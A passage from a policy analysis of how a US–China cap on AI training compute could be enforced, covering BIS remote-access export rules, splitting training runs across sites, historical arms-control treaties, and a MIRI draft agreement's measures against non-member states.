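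A customer that rented 750 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation could carry out

$$750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is more than twice the MIRI ceiling and less than half a per cent of a $5 \times 10^{26}$ run. The table shows how long each run would take on chips that need no licence.

| Run | On 750 H100s | Sites of 750 H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
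|---|---|---|
| MIRI ceiling, $10^{24}$ FLOP | 39 days | 1 |
| $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 5 years | 22 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 53 years | 214 |

The threshold is therefore low enough for a cap near today's frontier, since no one could complete a run of that size unnoticed on a single permitted rental, but it is far too high for the MIRI ceiling. MIRI's draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. That is about 250,000 TPP, or one forty-seventh of what BIS allows. A training run at the MIRI ceiling takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at the October rental price of $2.74 an hour.

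TPP also measures capacity, not work done. A customer that keeps its 750 chips for a year instead of 90 days can do four times as much training without getting closer to the threshold. This hardly matters for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but a cap on training has to count operations.

It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together what it provides to several Chinese customers. If it doesn't have to, two separately owned companies cooperating on a model could each rent 750 H100s in the same building.

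### Splitting a run across many sites

A developer could try to combine many rentals, each below the threshold. Whether this is possible depends on how much data the sites must exchange.

In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites average the changes they have made and continue from the result. For a model of a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, this means sending about two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, that takes

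$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds}$$

or 27 minutes. A training step takes seconds, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before averaging its changes with those from the other sites. In tests with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating about 500 times less. If a step takes 20 seconds, sites that exchange changes every 500 steps do so about once every three hours, which makes 27 minutes per exchange a tolerable delay. Compressing the changes shortens that time.

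Others have since used similar methods over the ordinary internet. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the rule of thumb $6ND$. In March 2026 a group of volunteers and companies released Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The second run used eight times as much compute as the first, but still only half the MIRI ceiling and a thousandth of the compute of a $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run.

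Splitting the large run across 214 sites would be much harder than these results suggest. A site with 750 H100s would have enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model, so each site could hold its own copy. But each extra copy adds less than the one before, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. The published experiments used between a few and a few dozen groups of chips. With more than 200, a developer would have to accept a large loss of efficiency or redesign the method, and would risk about a billion dollars of rent on something no one has tried. Using five sites of 32,000 H100s would be far easier technically, but each site would be more than forty times over the threshold.

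Splitting the run across sites probably wouldn't help legally. Sites that train one model together have a digital link and work towards the same result, so BIS would surely call them linked. The company could argue that they share no resources and balance no workloads, since each trains a separate copy of the model and sends a file every few hours. That argument might be worth making in court, but by then the company would already have lost its chip supply.

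Splitting a training run across operators is hard to detect. An operator who rents 750 H100s to a small company in Singapore cannot know that the same people have rented chips from dozens of other operators. It would see two terabytes of data leave its site every few hours, as it might with a film studio. To spot the pattern, some authority would have to compare customer records across companies and countries, which nobody does now. Splitting is already a plausible way to evade the rule for runs of around $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which need 22 sites.

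### Earlier attempts, and whether BIS has the authority

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that its export controls did not cover renting out computers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. On this view, there is no export because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The doubts about Commerce's order on Anthropic's Fable model rest on similar reasoning.

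The Commerce Department began by proposing, in January 2024, that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreigner who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies objected to the cost and to losing customers who valued their privacy, and the department never issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still revive them.

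For a bilateral limit, that proposal had two advantages over BIS's current rule. It covered foreign customers from every country, and its reporting duty depended on what they were training. But it left out American customers and cloud companies that were neither American nor resellers of American services.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority to control remote use of a sensitive item in the same way as its export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate did not pass it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the bill's supporters would then have to start again.

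BIS then issued the rule without the Act. Its best argument is that its regulations have long treated a change in how someone uses a controlled item as a transfer. On that reading, a data centre that lets a new Chinese customer use its chips has transferred them, and BIS may require a licence. The argument works reasonably well for new customers but is much weaker for services that existed before the rule, since nothing about them has changed. WilmerHale point out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licences for those existing services would lift.

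BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. In its view, the October 2023 rule required a licence if a Chinese company had bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deployments contestable, and Katten advise companies to talk to a lawyer before doing so. ByteDance's planned chips in Malaysia could fall under this older test if they provide most of a site's computing power.

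A court may not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the rule rests, exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The most likely challenger would be a company that BIS had tried to punish, and a company that depends on Nvidia has good reason to avoid a dispute with the agency. The rule may therefore operate for years on an uncertain legal basis, which would be enough for a trade restriction, though a treaty partner would want a firmer one.

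### Enforcement

BIS has no inspectors in Malaysian data centres and no right to send them there without permission. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS instead relies on the sellers to check on their customers. Nvidia and the server makers want to stay out of trouble, every large data centre operator wants to buy their next generation of chips, and a refusal to answer questions now counts against both seller and buyer.

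This should work well against honest operators but poorly against dishonest ones. A cloud company can give the seller a customer list in which a Chinese developer appears as a newly founded firm in Singapore. The seller has met its duty if it had no reason to doubt the list. Resellers make it easier to hide the developer, since the company that signs the contract may pass the computing power on to others. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to renegotiate contracts, because existing ones often give them no right to ask who their customers' customers are.

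Operators, unlike sellers, can also see from their own meters and network equipment how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how heavily. An operator that looked at these data could tell a company with 20 employees and 700 fully loaded GPUs from an ordinary start-up. But the rule gives operators little reason to look. They must know who their customers are, and knowing anything more about them increases their legal risk.

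BIS may also allow a good deal of renting by Chinese customers. It will judge applications under Section 744.24 case by case, whereas it starts from a presumption of refusal for direct sales of the most advanced chips to China. Licences could become part of the bargaining at the next summit, as the ownership rule for blacklisted companies did in 2025. The first sign of how much BIS will allow will be how many data centres have a licence on 17 February and how many have dropped their Chinese customers instead.

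If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers will lose most of their legal access to large overseas clusters by the spring of 2027. That would close the easiest route for leakage by Chinese developers before any limit exists, but it would not affect leakage by American developers.

### Adapting the rule to a limit on both countries

The table compares Section 744.24 with what a bilateral limit would need.

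| | Section 744.24 | A bilateral limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work it restricts | Companies based in China and other restricted places | American and Chinese developers, and ideally everyone |
| What triggers it | Computing capacity above 12 million TPP | Total operations in one training run |
| Permitted work | Only recommendation systems, unless licensed | Everything below the cap |
| Who enforces it | The United States | Both governments |
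| Sites in the United States | Not covered | Covered by American law at home |

The rules would be simple to extend to American developers, at least on paper. BIS could require a licence whenever advanced chips abroad will be used for a training run above the cap, regardless of who directs it. The same section of the rules would then cover OpenAI's use of chips in Abu Dhabi and ByteDance's in Johor. The United States could also regulate developers directly. Without either measure, China would be agreeing to a limit that Washington enforced on Chinese companies renting chips abroad but trusted American companies to follow.

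China would need a counterpart rule for its own developers and cloud companies. Alibaba and Huawei both sell cloud services from data centres outside China, and some of these use chips that BIS has little control over. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods, and Beijing has claimed authority abroad. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for some products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them a month later. A Chinese rule could require developers to report every large rental of computing power abroad and forbid Chinese operators from hosting a training run above the cap.

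Each set of records would then be a check on the other. If ByteDance declared 36,000 chips to Beijing and BIS's records of data centres showed 50,000, someone would have to explain the difference. This check is less useful to China than to the United States, because the American government can ask Nvidia and its customers about almost any large cluster, while Beijing has no such source for what American developers do on American chips in the Gulf. Beijing would have to rely on Washington's records or insist on seeing the data centres' own.

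The biggest change would be to base the rule on what the chips are used for instead of who rents them. BIS has taken small steps towards this. The exception for recommendation systems depends on use, and in May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew chips would train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. A test of use would also give China a reason to cooperate, because its companies could again rent chips for permitted work. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to deny China computing power, so they would probably object to restoring that access.

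An operator can apply part of such a test from its bills. Even with its chips at peak speed the whole time, a customer that wanted to reach the MIRI ceiling would need at least

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 280{,}000 \text{ H100-hours}$$

A customer who used less than this total could not have broken the cap on that operator's chips. But 32 H100s reach it in a year, and thousands of ordinary customers rent that many. With a cap of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the total is 139 million H100-hours, or 16,000 chips running for a year. Very few customers rent that many, so officials could look at each of them individually.

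For customers above the line, the operator would still have to tell training from other work. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies do this from data they already collect, without reading the customer's code. A conventional training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with use. The difference is less clear for reasoning models. Developers train them largely by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successes, and most of that computation looks the same as answering users' questions. An operator could therefore be fairly sure that a customer was running a large workload without knowing whether it was training.

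The developer would therefore have to declare large runs and give inspectors enough records to confirm the total. The American and Chinese governments could require this of their own developers. For an Indian or Emirati company renting American chips, the requirement would have to be a condition of the chip licence, which the data centre operator would pass on in its contract with the company. If the company owned its data centre and ran it on Chinese chips, there would be no separate operator and no American licence, so only China, through its export rules, or the host state could impose the requirement.

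## Treaty clauses and pressure on states outside the agreement

A US–China treaty could not oblige India or the United Arab Emirates to do anything, because under international law a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't agreed to it. The two governments could only restrict what they and their own companies did abroad, and put pressure on other states. Earlier agreements among a few powers used both approaches, with mixed results.

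### Keeping the parties' own work at home

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited defences against long-range missiles because each side feared that the other might strike first if it were well defended. In Article IX, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party undertook "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory" the systems that the treaty limited. The Soviet Union could not, for example, put interceptors in Cuba. An agreed statement extended the ban on transfers to blueprints and technical descriptions, so the United States could not give Britain the plans for its interceptors.

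The parties seem to have complied with Article IX for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 and left the following June, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. It later built missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland.

Members could take complaints about each other's compliance to a Standing Consultative Commission, but it could not punish anyone (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The process was also slow compared with a large training run, which takes about three months. The United States began complaining about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

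The wording of Article IX would suit a training limit if model weights and unpublished methods replaced blueprints. But Article IX was easier to carry out, because the two governments controlled all the hardware and hardly any other state could have afforded it. AI chips are sold commercially, and third countries already have perhaps a million H100-equivalents.

Germany after the First World War shows how a country under treaty limits can continue restricted work abroad if other countries are willing to host it. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) denied Germany tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The submarine ban was territorial, forbidding anyone to build or acquire one "in Germany". In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's secret backing, set up a design company in The Hague. Its engineers designed submarines for Turkey, Finland and Spain, which kept up their skills. One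 of the Finnish boats was the prototype for Germany's first new U-boats, which entered service in 1935.

The German army trained and tested weapons in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. It ran a tank school near Kazan, a site for testing gas, and a flying school at Lipetsk that trained roughly 120 fighter pilots. In return, the Soviet Union got German expertise. Versailles forbade Germany to send military missions abroad, so this was mostly a failure of enforcement. Allied inspectors had no rights in the Soviet Union, and they left Germany in early 1927. The Manchester Guardian had exposed part of the arrangement a few weeks earlier, but the schools stayed open until Hitler's government closed them in 1933.

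This method of evasion would work better for AI developers than it did for Germany. Germany could keep only designs and trained people abroad, and later had to build its fleet and air force at home. A developer could complete a forbidden model in a host state and send it home over a network. The main difference is that the victors imposed Versailles on Germany, whereas the US and Chinese governments would have chosen their limit, so they should have less reason to help companies evade it.

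### Building for outsiders

Chip makers and cloud companies are in a similar position to the shipyards of the 1920s, most of which were in the countries that agreed to limit battleships. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. Article V banned battleships over 35,000 tons "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). The ban applied to an American yard building one for Brazil as well as to the US Navy ordering one from a Dutch yard.

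The treaty also had four articles about ships for other countries. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent for training.

| Article | Rule for warships | Equivalent for training |
|---|---|---|
| XV | No yard in a party may build a ship above the limits for an outsider | No cloud company may host a run above the cap for a foreign customer |
| XVI | Parties must report outsiders' orders, with the dates and the ship's particulars | Parties must report large foreign orders for chips or computing time |
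| XVII | A party at war may not take over a ship it is building for another country | A party may not seize a foreign customer's chips or model for its own use |
| XVIII | No gift, sale or transfer of a warship to a foreign navy | No transfer of weights above the cap |

Article XVII probably reflected recent experience. In 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its yards were building for the Ottoman Empire. Without such a rule, a party could build up a reserve of warships under a foreign customer's name. An American cloud company could do the same with a cluster in Abu Dhabi that nominally belonged to someone else.

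No shipyard in the five countries that signed the Washington Naval Treaty built an oversized battleship for an outside country while the treaty was in force. This is weak evidence that the treaty's articles on foreign orders worked, since few outside countries could have paid for such a ship. Similar rules would work well for companies that host AI training but less well for companies that only sell chips, because a shipyard knows how big a ship it is building, while Nvidia can't tell from an order what the customer will train.

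### When an outsider passes the cap

The naval limits broke down because Japan, a party to them that resented its smaller quota, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in London in 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit but added an exception in Article 25, which let a party exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a larger ship (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). The party first had to tell the others what it planned and why, and then consult them for three months. It could exceed the limit only as far as its own security required.

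The parties soon used this clause, on poor evidence. In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its building plans, saying there was "no fair disarmament treaty to which Japan is a party" (quoted on ibiblio). During the consultations that followed, a French diplomat said, in a statement the US State Department later published, that his government could not establish for certain that Japan was building ships over the limit. *Navy Strength*, an April 1938 news report on Papers Past, said that France would keep to the limit until another European power broke it, and that Japanese naval circles expected to build bigger ships if the others did.

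On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The minister responsible for the Royal Navy told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Four days later another minister said that talks with Japan would achieve nothing, given its refusal to share information (Hansard, 1938). Japan had started work on the Yamato the previous November. The ship came to about 64,000 tons, far above even the new limit.

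Such a clause has the advantage of letting parties respond to an outsider without abandoning the agreement. It would suit a limit meant to slow a race while keeping a balance, such as Amodei's speed limit, because both governments would want permission to keep up with a third country. But if the limit is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, matching the outsider would only produce more dangerous models. Consultation would also have to be much faster than in 1938, because the outsider could finish its training run within the three months.

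### Trade restrictions that brought outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators. Production could move to countries that hadn't joined, a problem known as leakage. The original version of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, therefore required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year. Parties then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-parties too.

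Later amendments made the article stricter, and UNEP's current version also bans exports of the chemicals to outsiders. It bans new subsidies, credits and insurance for exporting plants or technology to make the chemicals, too. An outsider can avoid the main trade bans if it follows the rules and submits data to prove it. Countries that joined but refused later amendments also lost trade. According to an official summary by the Global Atmosphere Division, a party that had not ratified the 1990 amendment or submitted its data by May 1993 would count as an outsider for the newly added chemicals.

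About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Its trade restrictions were only part of the reason. India and China stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund started at $160 million for three years and was to grow to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

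A training limit could copy the Montreal Protocol's ban on financing plants abroad, its exemption for outsiders that comply, and its fund. WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes mandatory import and export licences, which resemble the licences the United States already requires for some chips. Trade bans on finished goods would be harder to copy. The Protocol's parties considered barring products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They addressed the question in Decision V/17, which UNEP lists, and concluded that a ban was not feasible. A ban on software written by a forbidden model would raise the same problem, because customs officers could find no trace of the model in it.

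CFCs also had substitutes that worked nearly as well, but a government that wants the world's most capable AI model has no substitute for it.

### Five clauses for a bilateral limit

The following draft combines the useful parts of these treaties. It is a plain-language illustration, and lawyers would need to define many of its terms.

1. No training abroad. Neither party will carry out, direct, finance or host a training run above the cap anywhere in the world. Each will prevent its citizens, residents and companies from doing so, including foreign subsidiaries and companies that were based there when the treaty was signed.
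2. No transfers. Neither party will let anyone under its authority supply chips, computing time, model weights or unpublished training methods for such a run. Suppliers must put the same condition in their contracts, and buyers must pass it on.
3. Shared information. Each party will give the other a list of all sites in third countries with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents that its companies own, operate, supply or rent. It will report new sites within 30 days of the contract and name the main users.
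4. Revision. If an outsider starts a run above the cap, either party may call a meeting within 72 hours. The parties will share their evidence and first try to stop the run. If they fail, they may change the cap by agreement. After 30 days without agreement, either may exceed it, but only up to the size of the outsider's run.
5. Outsiders that comply. The parties will treat a state that observes the cap and accepts inspections as if it had joined, even if it refuses to sign.

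The reporting threshold in the third clause suits a cap near today's frontier. A site with 10,000 H100s would take about four years to complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of that size without help. The threshold would be useless under the MIRI ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because the same site could finish a forbidden run in three days.

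The fourth clause gives a government that regrets the limit a reason to quietly help a friendly country exceed it, since the government could then claim the right to do the same. The clause should therefore not apply to a party whose own companies, chips or money made the outsider's run possible. For a limit like MIRI's, the drafters should leave out the right to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such right, but it allows officials to immediately tighten the thresholds for 30 days if delay would be dangerous.

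### The MIRI draft's measures against outsiders

Scher and colleagues would go much further than these five clauses. They want non-members to have no AI chips that nobody monitors, and they would let members use force if everything else failed. The measures escalate roughly as follows:

- Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops.
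- Members could use their intelligence services to look for dangerous projects in non-member states, and would offer asylum to people who reported them.
- If they found one, they could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
- As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy the hardware in a military strike.

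Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could prohibit this too.

The draft sets limits on the use of force. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. The attacker could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government, but it would not need permission beforehand. The executive council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

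The threshold for these measures is also very low. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover a French company that used as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a model thousands of people already have on their own servers. A strike on Paris in response would hardly be proportionate, but no French government would want to rely on the council to agree.

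Scher and colleagues justify force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies to armed attacks, and many governments deny that it permits a strike on a threat that may be years away. Members of the agreement could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but the country they hit would not have agreed to this. The Security Council would be little help against Britain or France, because both can veto its decisions.

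The precedents in the draft mostly involve adversaries of the United States. A cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most plausible hosts for frontier training are American partners, and India, Britain and France have nuclear weapons. A threat of force that is credible against a small, isolated state is hardly credible against those three.

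### Would nearly every state join?

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could use their influence to draw in nearly all other states. They think other governments would join once they understood the danger. Members would also get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work, and sanctions could persuade states that still refused.

This argument assumes a coalition that is very worried about superintelligence. Leaders in Delhi and Abu Dhabi would need little pressure to join if they shared that worry, but otherwise they would see the limit as an attempt by the two leading countries to stay ahead. The NPT has 191 members, which fits the prediction that nearly everyone would join. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. Nearly every country could likewise join a training limit while the few that most want to train frontier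 AI stay out.

The terms of membership would deter some governments. Under the MIRI draft, the executive council could amend the agreement by consensus, and its amendments would bind every member. Other members could only make recommendations. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country that joined to get chips would therefore hold them on terms that Washington and Beijing could change.

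The Gulf states have the most experience of playing the United States and China off against each other. *Trump's AI thaw*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says the Biden administration restricted their access to advanced chips in late 2023. Chinese companies then offered them AI platforms with few conditions, and the Trump administration eased the restrictions partly because it feared losing the region to Beijing. Even after that, Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai. ECFR says the Gulf states hope to attract "model training that might not be viable in more politically polarised environments".

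A joint limit would weaken this strategy, because neither power could outbid the other by offering help with a forbidden run. Hosting income is also a weak motive. At the rates given earlier, a one-gigawatt site would earn about $24 billion a year from ordinary customers, while the premium for hosting one forbidden run would be about $156 million. The Emirates would be foolish to risk their ordinary revenue for that premium. They would hold out mainly if they wanted a frontier model of their own or better terms for joining.

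India would probably be the hardest to persuade. Its old objection to the NPT's special rights would apply even more strongly to the MIRI draft, which gives such rights to only two countries, one of them China, with which India has a border dispute. Penalties have not worked well against India. The United States imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in 1998, lifted most of them in 2001, and later agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. A threat to cut off ordinary chips would also hurt Apple, which assembles many of its phones there. But India joined the Montreal Protocol once other countries offered money. It might accept the fifth clause above, which would let it follow the cap and buy chips without signing a treaty it considers unequal.

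Europe objects less to a limit than to being excluded. The Brussels Times reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slower AI development in September 2026, and that eight member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Europe had no part in the US–China talks, but it has a strong claim to a seat on the council proposed in the MIRI draft. The council could admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", and Europe has such leverage because ASML's lithography machines come from the Netherlands. Each new member would get a veto, so admitting Europe and India would make the agreement fairer but harder to update.

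### Inducements and penalties

Penalties are most useful before a run starts. A ban on chip sales can keep a site from becoming big enough for the run, and losing the American and Chinese markets would deter a commercial developer. Most other sanctions take months or years to hurt, and by then the model would be finished. Penalties can also drive buyers to other suppliers. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that if the United States forces countries to pick sides, more may turn to China's cheaper, more open models. If China were a partner in the limit, those countries could still get Chinese models trained below the cap, but China would not help them exceed it.

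Inducements would cost little compared with what the two powers spend on AI. At October's rental prices, the $240 million that the ozone fund offered would pay for 10,000 H100s for a year. Subsidised computing power might satisfy countries that want AI for hospitals or universities, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted its own world-class developer. Such a government could keep demanding more by threatening to start training.

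Some countries might value a promise as much as money. In February 1922, the signatories of another treaty, on islands in the Pacific, wrote to the Netherlands and Portugal, which had not signed it. In its note, included in the UK Foreign Office volume, Britain said it was "firmly resolved to respect the rights of the Netherlands" there. Washington and Beijing could similarly promise that any country observing the cap would keep its access to chips and to models below the cap. After the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, many governments would want that promise in writing.

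The best approach would probably be to supply chips and computing power to countries that accept inspections and refuse them to countries that don't. The Montreal Protocol took roughly this approach. The offer has to come at the same time as the limit, because a country that has spent three years building its own supply of chips would want much more in return for giving it up.

### Would Washington and Beijing enforce it together?

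Each government would be tempted to excuse its friends. If an Emirati laboratory used American chips to train a model above the cap, the United States might gain access to the model, and could lose contracts and the use of an air base if it punished the laboratory. China would face a similar choice if Russia trained such a model on Huawei chips. In both cases, the power that ignored the training run would get most of the benefit, while the whole world would share the danger.

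The United States and China have both supported nuclear exports to states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, to exempt India from its rule against supplying such states. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, although other members objected that the group's rules forbade it.

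The United States and China have also enforced rules together. Both voted for UN sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and did so several more times up to 2017. In 2022, when relations were much worse, China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. Joint enforcement of a training limit would probably depend just as much on the wider relationship, and a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end it.

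China is already building its own network of partners through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 to focus on open models and developing countries. The Brussels Times warns of an American club for allies and a Chinese club for the Global South. If the two powers agreed on a cap, Beijing could use its organisation to get members to comply. If they didn't trust each other, the members of each club might be able to train without interference from their patron.

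A treaty could discourage favouritism by holding each party responsible for training runs on chips it had licensed or sold. A forbidden run in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would then count as an American violation, and one in Russia on Huawei chips as a Chinese violation. Nearly all large sites abroad use American chips, so Washington would have to do most of the policing and would want strong powers to inspect those sites. It might accept responsibility only for chips sold after the treaty took effect, which would leave out every chip already abroad.
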